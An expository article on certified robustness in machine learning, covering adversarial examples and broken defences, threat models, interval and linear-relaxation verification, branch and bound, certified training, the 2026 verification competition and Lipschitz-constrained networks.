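# Certified robustness in machine learning, from image classifiers to recommender systems

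## What a robustness certificate states

Certified robustness is a branch of machine learning that proves limits on how much an attacker can change a model's output. The model is usually a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for photographs. An attacker tries to make the answer wrong by altering the input or the model's training data. A certificate is a proof that, for one input, no alteration up to a stated size changes the answer, whether the attack method is known or unknown.

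The field grew out of work on adversarial examples, which Battista Biggio, Christian Szegedy and their co-authors described in 2013. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model's output wrong. In images, the change can be too small for a person to see. Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, which measures how wrong its answers are. An attacker uses the same tools to raise the loss by adjusting the input while keeping the weights fixed. The standard procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point near the original input and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, moving back inside the permitted region whenever a step leaves it.

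### Why tested defences kept failing

Researchers proposed defences, tested them against the attacks they knew, and reported high accuracy, but other researchers then broke them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at the ICLR conference that year. They found that seven worked by obscuring the gradient, the slope an attacker follows to increase the classifier's error. Some of these cleaned up the image before classifying it, using a step with no usable gradient. A cleaned image is nearly the same as the original, so an attacker can run this step as usual but treat it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. This and two related techniques broke six of the seven defences completely and the other one partly.

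By 2020 most designers of defences had learned to test against adaptive attacks, which are built for the specific defence being tested. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they picked from leading conferences, though almost all had been tested this way. The original tests had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

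Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that failed under later analysis, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes this cycle of publishing and breaking defences as persistent. Breaking a defence may also be getting easier. In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that AI agents together broke 37% of real research defences and 87% of simplified ones written as exercises.

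One successful attack is enough to show that a defence fails, so, as Athalye and colleagues point out, a defender must show that no attack can succeed. Even careful testing against many attacks cannot show this, because an untried one may still succeed.

Adversarial training is the empirical defence that has lasted. During training, the program attacks the current model, usually with PGD, and then trains on the attacked inputs. In symbols, it looks for weights θ that approximately solve

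minimise over θ: the average over training pairs (x, y) of max { loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε },

where δ is the attacker's change and ε its largest permitted size. The two ICLR defences that did not depend on spoiled gradients were both forms of it.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests such models with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyses the 98 models that RobustBench lists for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, at the usual budget. The most robust model classifies 75.28% of the test images correctly under attack and 93.6% without one; the average under attack is 53.44%. The best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of clean images right. The defence also scales poorly with model size, and a model trained against one kind of change may be weak against another, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*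 notes. The robust figures for these models can only go down, because a new attack may find adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed but cannot undo those already found.

### Threat models, budgets and distances

A proof needs a precise statement of the attacks it rules out. This statement, called the threat model, specifies what an attacker may change and the largest change allowed, called the budget. Most work on certificates assumes a "white-box" attacker, who knows the model's design and all its weights, so the proof doesn't depend on secrecy.

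For inputs made of numbers, the budget is usually a distance. Take an input with three coordinates and a change of (0.3, 0, −0.4). Four distances are in common use:

- The l1 distance adds up the absolute changes, here 0.7.
- The l2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, here 0.5.
- The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any single coordinate, here 0.4.
- The l0 distance counts the coordinates that change at all, here 2.

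In two dimensions, the points within a given distance of an input form a diamond under l1, a circle under l2 and a square under l-infinity. The choice of distance reflects a guess about what the attacker can change. An l-infinity budget of 8/255, used for the RobustBench figures above, lets the attacker change all the colour values in an image at once, each by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. An l0 budget fits an attacker who can set a few features to any value but can't change the others.

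Attackers can also act at different times. An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model. A poisoning attack changes or adds training data so that training produces a faulty model. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, stresses that protection against one kind of attack may not protect against the other. For example, adversarial training may make a model robust to small changes in each test image but fail to protect it against a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in the training set.

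### The formal statement and a worked example

Write F(x) for the class that a model assigns to input x. A certificate against evasion at budget ε is a proof that

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

A certificate against poisoning guarantees that a model trained on any dataset D′ within the budget gives a fixed input x the same class as the model trained on the original dataset D. Like a certificate against changes to the input, it guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, so a wrong prediction can also be certified. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) object strongly to this in *Position*.

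Most classifiers compute a score for each class and return the class with the highest score. The margin is the gap between that score and the next highest. Proving that F stays constant therefore means finding the smallest gap, over all permitted inputs, between the score of the originally predicted class and that of any other class, and checking that it is above zero.

For a linear classifier this takes one line of arithmetic. Let the score be w·x + b, with w = (3, 4) and b = −2, and let the class be "positive" when the score is above zero. At x = (1, 1) the score is 3 + 4 − 2 = 5. A change δ moves the score by w·δ, so the attacker needs w·δ = −5 to reach the boundary, and wants to get there as cheaply as possible. By Hölder's inequality, a change of size ε lowers the score by at most ε times the "dual" norm of w. The dual of l2 is l2 itself, and l1 and l-infinity are each other's duals.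 The exact radius is the score divided by that dual norm:

| Distance limiting the attacker | Dual norm of w | Exact radius | Cheapest point on the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | √(3² + 4²) = 5 | 5/5 = 1 | (0.4, 0.2) |
| l-infinity | 3 + 4 = 7 | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 | (2/7, 2/7) |
| l1 | max(3, 4) = 4 | 5/4 = 1.25 | (1, −0.25) |

The last column gives the result of the attacker's best move under each norm. Under l2, the attacker moves the input in the direction opposite to w. Under l-infinity, the attacker lowers both coordinates by the same amount. Under l1, the attacker changes only the second coordinate, which has the larger weight. Each resulting point scores exactly zero, and the inequality certifies that no smaller change can reach that score, so the certificate is tight.

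In the l0 case, the range of valid inputs is part of the threat model because it affects how many coordinates the attacker has to change. If coordinates can take any value, lowering just the second one below −0.25 flips the class. If they must lie between 0 and 1, setting either one to 0 leaves a positive score (1 or 2), so the attacker has to change both.

### Sound, complete and probabilistic methods

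Methods for producing certificates differ in what they guarantee. A sound method never certifies a vulnerable input. If the method is also complete, it certifies every robust input, so any input it does not certify has an adversarial example. If a sound method is incomplete, an input it does not certify may be vulnerable, or the method's estimate may be too loose to prove that the input is robust.

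Complete methods can require an impractical amount of computation. In a ReLU network, each unit passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If we fix which units are on and which are off, the network is a linear function and the smallest margin is easy to find. But each unit that the attacker could switch either way doubles the number of cases, and fifty such units already give about 10^15. Search algorithms skip most of these cases in practice, but not in the worst case. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), notes that complete verification is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. Unless P = NP, even an approximate method cannot run in polynomial time and guarantee to certify a fixed fraction of the true radius.

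Ensembles of decision trees pose a similar difficulty. A single tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features and ends at a leaf that holds a number. It is easy to check because each leaf covers a box of inputs, and the boxes can be checked one at a time. An ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees, so an attacker has to look for one leaf from every tree such that all the boxes overlap. This search can encode 3-SAT, the famously hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of three-part conditions. The encoding uses one small tree per condition, which returns 1 if the input satisfies the condition and 0 if not, and an attack budget large enough to set each feature either way. The total can reach the number of conditions exactly when some choice of values satisfies them all. A fast exact checker for all tree ensembles would therefore also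 solve 3-SAT quickly.

Sound but incomplete methods give up some tightness for speed. They compute a lower bound on the smallest margin and certify the input if that bound is positive. Their proofs are still deterministic, so any certificate they issue is true.

Other methods sample at random, and their certificates hold with high probability, commonly 99.9%. The uncertainty comes from the sampling and does not depend on the attacker. At 99.9%, the procedure wrongly certifies a vulnerable input in at most one run in a thousand. Over a test set of 10,000 inputs, that allows up to ten false certificates on average, which is tolerable for a benchmark but perhaps less so for a single important decision.

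### How attacks and certificates bound the true figure

The certified radius of an input is the largest distance within which a method has proved that the prediction does not change. It can be smaller than the true distance to the nearest change of class, but if the method is sound, it never exceeds it. Certified accuracy at budget ε is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate at ε. People ultimately care about the robust test error, which is the share of test inputs that the model misclassifies or that an attacker can make it misclassify within the budget.

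Nobody can usually compute the robust test error of a large network, but it is possible to trap it. Every input that an attack breaks is certainly an error, so an attack gives a lower bound. Every correct input with a certificate is certainly safe, so a certificate gives an upper bound:

1 − accuracy under attack ≤ robust test error ≤ 1 − certified accuracy.

In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained one network design in several ways on CIFAR-10, then attacked each resulting network and ran a verifier on it. Below, "PGD" means adversarial training, "IBP" means training on a provable upper bound of the loss, and "MTL-IBP" means training on a weighted mix of the two losses. Budgets are l-infinity distances and all results are percentages.

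| Training, budget | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Robust test error lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 2/255 | 88.67 | about 0 | 72.41 | 27.59 and about 100 |
| IBP, 2/255 | 67.49 | 55.99 | 56.10 | 43.90 and 44.01 |
| MTL-IBP, 2/255 | 78.82 | 64.41 | 67.69 | 32.31 and 35.59 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 78.71 | about 0 | 35.93 | 64.07 and about 100 |
| MTL-IBP, 8/255 | 54.28 | 35.41 | 36.02 | 63.98 and 64.59 |

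The zeros reflect the limits of the verifier, which had 1,000 seconds per image and certified none of the first ten, so Mao and colleagues entered "about 0" for the whole test set. The PGD network at 2/255 may well be the most robust of the three, and Li and colleagues report that complete verifiers do certify high robustness for some small adversarially trained networks. But there is no assurance that the next attack won't greatly reduce the PGD network's 72.41%. The IBP network's error is known to within about a tenth of a point and is clearly worse than the MTL-IBP network's. A narrow gap shows that a model's robustness has been measured well, but is little guide to how robust the model is.

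*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes adversarial training as reducing a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and certified training as reducing an upper bound. The true worst-case loss can be well above the lower bound but can't exceed the upper one. Certified training is therefore safer, but it reduces accuracy on unperturbed inputs. MTL-IBP, a certified method, is nearly ten points less accurate than PGD, an adversarial method, at a perturbation size of 2/255, and over twenty-four points less accurate at 8/255.

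Attack results also help people who build verifiers. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports results from a fast incomplete verifier alongside accuracy under attack, which is an upper bound on the certified accuracy a complete verifier could reach.

At 8/255, the table's certified accuracy of 35.41% is far below the 75.28% accuracy under attack that tops RobustBench. The comparison somewhat favors the RobustBench figure, because accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy while certified accuracy is a lower bound, and because the RobustBench leader is a much larger network. The 35.41% is also not the best certified result. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) names networks with a built-in limit on sensitivity as the state of the art at this budget. Still, much of the robustness that attacks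 fail to disprove cannot yet be proved.

All of these figures concern a single label. A certificate can also cover a numerical score, by proving that the score stays within an interval, or a ranked list, such as a shop's ten recommendations for a customer. Unlike a label, a list can change in part, so its certificate gives the certified intersection size, which is the number of items from a given set that provably stay in the list under attack.

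## Bounding a neural network's output layer by layer

A neural network computes its scores in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and usually applies a simple function, such as ReLU, to each sum. A verifier can follow the whole set of permitted inputs through the layers, keeping at each one a region that contains every value the attacker could produce. The last region gives a lower bound on the margin, and if that bound is above zero, the input has a certificate. Simple regions take little computation, but they include values that no permitted input produces, which lowers the bound.

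A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to compare the main methods:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), output = h1 − h2.

At x = (1, 0.5) the hidden units are 1.5 and 0.5, so the output is 1. We treat the output as the margin. If the attacker can move each input by up to 0.3, x1 can range from 0.7 to 1.3 and x2 from 0.2 to 0.8.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network. For weighted sums it is convenient to store each interval as a centre and a radius. If the numbers entering a layer have centres μ and radii r, and the layer computes Wz + b, the results have

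centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is the weight matrix without its minus signs. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the next interval. In the example:

1. The sum x1 + x2 has centre 1.5 and radius 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, so it lies in [0.9, 2.1]. The difference x1 − x2 has centre 0.5 and the same radius, so it lies in [−0.1, 1.1].
2. ReLU leaves the first interval alone and cuts the second to [0, 1.1].
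3. The lowest conceivable output is the smallest h1 minus the largest h2, which is 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2.

The bound is negative, so the input gets no certificate. Yet no permitted input produces −0.2, because lowering h1 to 0.9 requires x1 = 0.7, while raising h2 to 1.1 requires x1 = 1.3. The method misses this conflict because it bounds each unit separately, ignoring that they share an input. In a deep network this happens at every layer, and Melis and colleagues note that the error grows with depth. But the method takes only about twice as much computation as running the network normally, and Cullen and colleagues describe it as more general than methods with tighter regions.

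### Linear relaxation and the CROWN family

Linear relaxation preserves much of the link between units by bounding each one with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. Write z for the weighted sum entering a ReLU, and suppose earlier bounds show that z lies between l and u. The unit is uncertain, and needs an approximation, only when l is negative and u is positive. Its graph then bends at zero, and because it bends upwards, it lies on or below the straight line joining its two ends:

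ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For the lower limit, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 will do.

CROWN, which Huan Zhang and co-authors introduced in 2018, substitutes these lines into the network, working backwards from the output to the input. It uses the upper line for each uncertain unit that lowers the output and the lower line for each one that raises it. This gives one linear function of the original input that never exceeds the true output. Finding its minimum takes the same arithmetic as for a linear classifier.

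In the example, x1 + x2 is always positive, so h1 needs no approximation. For h2, l = −0.1 and u = 1.1, which gives h2 ≤ (11/12)(x1 − x2 + 0.1). Therefore

output ≥ (x1 + x2) − (11/12)(x1 − x2 + 0.1) = (1/12)x1 + (23/12)x2 − 11/120.

Both coefficients are positive, so the minimum is at x1 = 0.7 and x2 = 0.2, where the bound equals 0.35. The input now has a certificate. The two contributions of x1 nearly cancel in this formula, and the interval bounds did not account for that.

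The choice of α makes no difference here, because h2 only lowers the output. It does affect the upper bound on the output, which is 2.1 with α = 0 and 1.6, the true maximum, with α = 1. An extension called alpha-CROWN tunes α separately for each uncertain unit by gradient ascent on the bound. Any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the tuning can stop at any time without risking a false certificate.

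Linear relaxation takes more computation in deep networks because the lines for each hidden unit depend on that unit's own l and u, and finding tight values for l and u requires further backward passes. CROWN-IBP reduces this computation by using intervals for the hidden layers and linear relaxation only for the final output.

### Branch and bound

The true minimum in the example is 0.4. When x1 is at least x2, the output is (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2x2, which is at least 0.4. When x1 is smaller than x2, h2 is zero and the output is x1 + x2, which is above 1.4. Branch and bound automates this reasoning by cases:

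1. Bound the output over the whole region, and stop if the bound is positive.
2. Otherwise choose an uncertain unit and split the problem in two, one case with the unit on and one with it off. In each case that unit is exactly linear.
3. Bound both cases, discard any with a positive bound, and split the rest again.
4. Stop when no cases remain, when a real adversarial example turns up, or when time runs out.

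Linear relaxation certifies the input at a budget of 0.3, but at 0.45 its lower bound falls to −0.1, which is too low to certify it. Splitting on h2 gives an "on" case, where the output is 2x2 and at least 0.1, and an "off" case, where the output is x1 + x2 and at least 0.6. Both bounds are positive, so splitting certifies the input at 0.45.

| Method | Lower bound at budget 0.3 | Certifies every budget below |
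|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.2 | 0.25 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.35 | 0.417 |
| Branch and bound | 0.4 | 0.5 |

At 0.5 the attacker can set x2 to zero and bring the output to exactly zero, so no sound method could go further.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the leading tool of this kind, alpha-beta-CROWN, which runs linear relaxation on graphics processors and builds each split into the bound. The "beta" is a multiplier for the condition that a split imposes. In the "off" case at budget 0.3, the condition is x1 − x2 ≤ 0. Adding β(x1 − x2) to the output, with β at least zero, cannot raise it, so the minimum of the new expression is still a valid lower bound. Increasing β from 0 to 1 changes the expression to 2x1 and raises the bound from 0.9 to 1.4, the exact value for that case.

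The tool also adds cutting planes, extra inequalities that remove impossible combinations of values, and passes some small networks to an integer programming solver. When a network has only a few inputs, splitting the input region can work better than splitting the hidden units. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits the input region for small problems and the hidden units for larger ReLU networks.

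### Training networks that are easier to certify

Verifiers perform poorly on networks that weren't trained for verification, including the adversarially trained ones in the earlier comparison. Certified training makes the network easier to verify. For each training image, it computes a lower bound on the true class's lead over every other class and uses these bounds instead of the actual leads to calculate the loss. This gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which training then reduces.

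Training with linear relaxations consistently produces worse networks than training with intervals, even though linear relaxations give tighter bounds. Melis and colleagues cite two explanations. Nikola Jovanović and co-authors found that tighter relaxations make the training objective less continuous and harder to optimise. Yuhao Mao and co-authors found that interval training produces networks on which interval bounds are fairly tight, while the alternatives do not.

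The small network above suggests how this second effect can arise. While both hidden units are on, the output is 2x2, so a budget of 0.3 can move it by only 0.6. Intervals allow for a movement of 1.2 because they count the influence of x1 through h1 and h2 separately, even though the two cancel. Interval training penalises such cancellations, which pushes the network towards weights for which the intervals are nearly right. The penalty also rules out useful functions that depend on cancellation, which is a plausible reason why networks trained purely on interval bounds lose so much ordinary accuracy.

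Newer methods reduce this penalty by combining interval bounds with attacks:

- SABR runs an attack to find a damaging point, then computes interval bounds over a small box around that point instead of the full permitted region. A smaller box means less accumulated error.
- TAPS trains the first part of the network with intervals and the second part with attacks, so that the attack's underestimate partly offsets the intervals' overestimate.
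- MTL-IBP, the weighted mix of losses from the earlier comparison, leaves the two calculations separate and adjusts their weights.

The losses in these methods are no longer guaranteed upper bounds, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. The certificates are still valid because a sound verifier checks the finished network over the full permitted region.

AD-CERT, which Melis and colleagues published in June 2026, changes the attack half of the mix. It first trains a "teacher" network adversarially. A "student" network of the same design then learns to match, on attacked images, the teacher's class probabilities for the clean versions, while an interval loss keeps the student certifiable. In ordinary adversarial training, the loss keeps falling as the correct class's lead grows, so no finite lead minimizes it. The teacher's probabilities set a finite target, which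 Melis and colleagues suggest makes the objective smoother.

The transfer requires training the student on attacked images. In a test without the interval loss, a student that copied its teacher only on clean images had 0.52% accuracy under attack at a budget of 8/255, while a student that learned from attacked images had 41.64%, close to the teacher's 42.48%.

With the interval loss, the CIFAR-10 student at 2/255 has 79.21% ordinary accuracy and 65.08% certified accuracy. The teacher's ordinary accuracy is about 9.5 points higher, but its certified accuracy is close to zero. CC-DIST, a rival method, matches the teacher's internal features instead of its probabilities. When Melis and colleagues reran CC-DIST with their own teacher and settings, its certified accuracy was 59.80%, compared with 65.20% for AD-CERT in the same setup. But CC-DIST's published certified accuracy is 64.60%, with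 higher ordinary accuracy than AD-CERT, so the choice of teacher and settings may explain much of the 5.4-point gap.

### Current accuracy on image benchmarks

The strongest recent results for ReLU networks come from AD-CERT and from retuned MTL-IBP networks that Konstantin Kaulen contributed to the verification competition. TinyImageNet, the largest standard dataset in this line of work, has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images. All budgets are l-infinity distances, and accuracies are percentages.

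| Dataset and budget | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 83.54 | 66.04 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned, wider network | 85.37 | 60.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 57.19 | 35.49 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.06 | 28.19 |
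| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 41.21 | 27.81 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned, wider network | 41.89 | 28.35 |

At 2/255, carefully tuning an older method, MTL-IBP, improved results more than the newer AD-CERT did. The retuned network beats AD-CERT on both measures, and its ordinary accuracy is almost five points higher than MTL-IBP's in the earlier comparison. At 8/255, certified accuracy has hardly changed. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* found that, with proper tuning, even plain interval training remains among the best ReLU methods at this budget when ordinary accuracy is the priority. SortNet, a network with a built-in limit on sensitivity, reaches 40.39% certified accuracy.

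These percentages are probably somewhat optimistic, because researchers in this area commonly choose training settings based on test-set results. When *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* instead used separate validation images from CIFAR-10, every method it compared produced a worse range of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy.

### The 2026 verification competition

The annual VNN-COMP competition runs verifiers on shared problems and hardware of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, an incorrect result loses 150, and a timeout earns none. The main track in July 2026 had 3,373 problems on 467 networks, with applications including aircraft collision avoidance, power grids, malware detection and image recognition.

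Alpha-beta-CROWN came first among thirteen tools. It settled 3,164 problems, or 94%, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck, from Stony Brook University, was close behind with 3,108 and no penalties. Its two developers built it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. PyRAT settled 2,679 problems and NeuralSAT 2,637.

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Problems | Settled by alpha-beta-CROWN | Settled by Vibecheck |
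|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 | 158 |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 | 178 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 111 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 16 |

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, tries an attack, then CROWN, then alpha-CROWN, and never splits, so its results give an idea of how much splitting adds. It found 1,007 counterexamples, close to the winner's total, but only 544 proofs. The comparison somewhat understates what simple methods can do, because the designers of several image sets had already removed the problems that basic CROWN could prove.

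The competition also shows that a certificate's reliability depends on the software that issues it. Eight of the thirteen tools received penalties, although the published count combines wrong answers with missing or invalid counterexamples. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, far more than any other tool. The designers of those problems had filtered out nearly all the ones with known counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues warn that the set may therefore not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also received ten penalties on other problems, so those 200 proofs need checking.

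Many verification algorithms also implicitly assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers, so answers very close to the boundary can depend on the hardware and software that run the network. In the long term, the organisers want to require a separately checkable proof for every claim that a property holds.

### What limits scale

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Verifiers handled VGG-16, with 138 million parameters, but struggled with transformers about two thousand times smaller. The VGG-16 set has only 18 problems, and some of them let the attacker change only a single pixel, so the result is weak evidence about certified accuracy on ImageNet as a whole. Difficulty depends more on how many units the perturbation budget leaves uncertain and how loose the bounds are for each operation. Transformers multiply and normalise quantities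 that all depend on the input, and these operations are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. To make the problems manageable, the designers cut the transformers down to two or three layers, and these classify only about 60% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly.

For networks built to be certifiable, the obstacle depends on the perturbation budget, and at 2/255 it is largely verification time. With 1,000 seconds per image, alpha-beta-CROWN left 6.58% of the test images undecided for the standard retuned network and 14.33% for the wider one. The true robust accuracy of the standard network therefore lies between 66.04% and 72.62%, and that of the wider one between 60.28% and 74.61%. Because these ranges overlap, the results don't show whether widening the network made it more or less robust.

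At 8/255, only 1.34% of images remain undecided for the standard network, so even a perfect verifier could raise its certified accuracy to at most 36.83%. Going higher would require a more robust network. The AD-CERT teacher at this budget has 41.99% accuracy under attack, but nobody has found a way to train a ReLU network of this kind that is both that robust and easy to certify.

Longer time limits for verification bring little benefit. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* reports that verifying its selected MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image and 208 hours with a limit of 100 seconds, and that both limits identified the same best trade-offs. It recommends designing training methods that produce networks that take little computation to verify, instead of using ever more computing time to certify a few extra images.

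## Networks with a built-in limit on sensitivity

Verification takes so long because the verifier has to calculate, for each image, how far an attacker could move the scores. Another approach is to build the network so that its scores cannot change faster than a known rate, whatever the input. The certified radius for a new input is then its margin divided by a constant set by that rate.

The rate is the Lipschitz constant. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if

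‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

For example, the earlier linear classifier with w = (3, 4) has L = 5 under the l2 distance. Distances from here on are l2 unless stated otherwise.

### From a margin to a radius

Suppose a network's whole vector of class scores has constant L. When an attacker changes the input by δ, the score vector moves by some Δ of length at most L‖δ‖. The gap between the predicted class y and another class j changes by Δ_y − Δ_j. This is the dot product of Δ with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the gap shrinks by at most √2·L‖δ‖. The prediction therefore cannot change while

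‖δ‖ < margin / (√2·L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) derived this certificate in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. The radius is the margin divided by √2 × L, so with a margin of 1 and L = 1 it is about 0.71. The smallest change in the scores that closes this margin lowers the top score by 0.5 and raises its rival by 0.5, which moves the score vector by √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) give the general form in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on these networks. The factor √2 becomes 2 if L is measured in l-infinity and 1 if it is measured in l1.

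Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a version of the bound that is never looser and often tighter. If the last layer is linear, with a weight vector w_i for each class, the gap between the scores of classes y and j changes at most ‖w_y − w_j‖ times as fast as the last layer's input. Similar classes tend to have similar weight vectors, so the gap between their scores changes slowly.

A large margin does not by itself guarantee a large certified radius. Multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies both the margin and the Lipschitz constant L by ten, so the radius does not change.

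### Why ordinary networks get poor bounds

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, so in practice people multiply the constants of the layers. A linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and ReLU's constant is 1. The product is a valid upper bound, but it is exact only if each layer's output points in the direction that the next layer stretches most.

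The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be much larger than the true constant of the whole network. If one layer multiplies two coordinates by 2 and ½, and the next multiplies them by ½ and 2, each layer can double a change, so the product is 4. But together they return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With ten such pairs, the product is about a million and the true constant is still 1. *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* (Delattre and Cao, 2025) gives an example with 110 linear layers, where the true constant is about 235 and the product is about 10^10.

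Tsuzuku and colleagues measured this on a small network trained in the ordinary way. The product of the layers' bounds was about 40 times the steepest slope that a search could find anywhere. Replacing that global slope with the slope near each input would have increased the certified radius by a factor of only 1.13, and the smallest successful attack was 1.82 times larger still. These estimates suggest that multiplying the bounds accounts for most of the lost radius.

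### Orthogonal layers

An orthogonal matrix W, one for which WᵀW is the identity, only rotates or reflects its input, so every vector keeps its length. Since W stretches no direction more than another, the alignment between successive layers doesn't matter, and the product bound of 1 is exact for any stack of such layers.

An ordinary training step would destroy this property. Brau and colleagues sort the remedies into three groups:

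- A penalty in the loss pushes WᵀW towards the identity. The weights end up nearly orthogonal, so the certificate still needs a separate calculation of their norms.
- A fixed formula turns unconstrained parameters into a suitable matrix. If Aᵀ = −A, for instance, the matrix exponential of A is orthogonal. In two dimensions A contains a single free number a, and the result is a rotation by a radians. Cayley layers use (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ instead, and BRO layers use reflections. For convolutions, both apply their formula separately at each spatial frequency, which adds Fourier transforms to every pass through the network.
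- The training algorithm itself moves only among orthogonal matrices, multiplying each one by a small rotation at every step.

The activation function also affects how large a distance the network can certify. Brau and colleagues point out that the best possible certificate, the true distance to the decision boundary, has slope 1 almost everywhere. A score that rises more slowly than this underestimates the distance. ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, but it is flat for negative inputs, so it maps both −1 and −2 to zero. Lipschitz networks therefore often use MinMax, which takes the units in pairs and outputs the larger value, then the smaller. Small changes keep their size because MinMax only reorders the numbers.

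### An extra class for "cannot certify"

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, introduced GloRo networks, which control the constant through the training objective instead of through orthogonal weights. A GloRo network has one extra output, written ⊥, for "abstain". If j is the predicted class and K_ij bounds how fast the gap between classes j and i can change, then

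score of ⊥ = the largest value of (score of i) + ε·K_ij over all classes i other than j.

The network returns class j only if its score exceeds that of ⊥. Suppose the top two scores are 2.0 and 1.2, the other scores are much lower, and K is 1.4. At a budget of 0.5, the score of ⊥ is 1.2 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 1.9, so the network returns the top class with a certificate. At a budget of 0.6, the score of ⊥ is 2.04, so the network abstains.

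The abstain label ⊥ is never correct, so a standard loss penalises the network whenever it abstains. Training can reduce that penalty by widening the margins or by lowering the constants. On CIFAR-10, the resulting bound on the constant was 15.8 and a search found a slope of 11.0, so the bound was at most about 1.4 times too high. On a standard network, the bound was several orders of magnitude higher.

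Leino and colleagues proved that if a classifier can certify a finite set of points using local bounds on its slope near each point, another classifier can certify all of them using a single bound that holds everywhere. The proof constructs a score that grows with distance from the decision boundary, but it does not show that training will find such a network.

The global constant has to be computed only once, after training. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images then took 0.4 seconds, and the certified accuracy was 58.4%. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) later extended the method to sets of classes. The network abstains unless each of its k highest-scoring classes is guaranteed to keep a higher score than every class outside the set, though the order within the set may change.

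### Scaling to ImageNet

*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) made two changes to GloRo that first extended deterministic certificates to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and much larger images.

Residual blocks make very deep networks trainable by adding a block's input x to its output g(x). The usual bound on the Lipschitz constant of x + g(x) is 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of g. This bound is exact only if x and g(x) change in the same direction, which rarely happens in high dimensions. LiResNet makes g a single convolution and applies the activation after the addition, so x + g(x) is one linear map whose norm is easy to compute directly.

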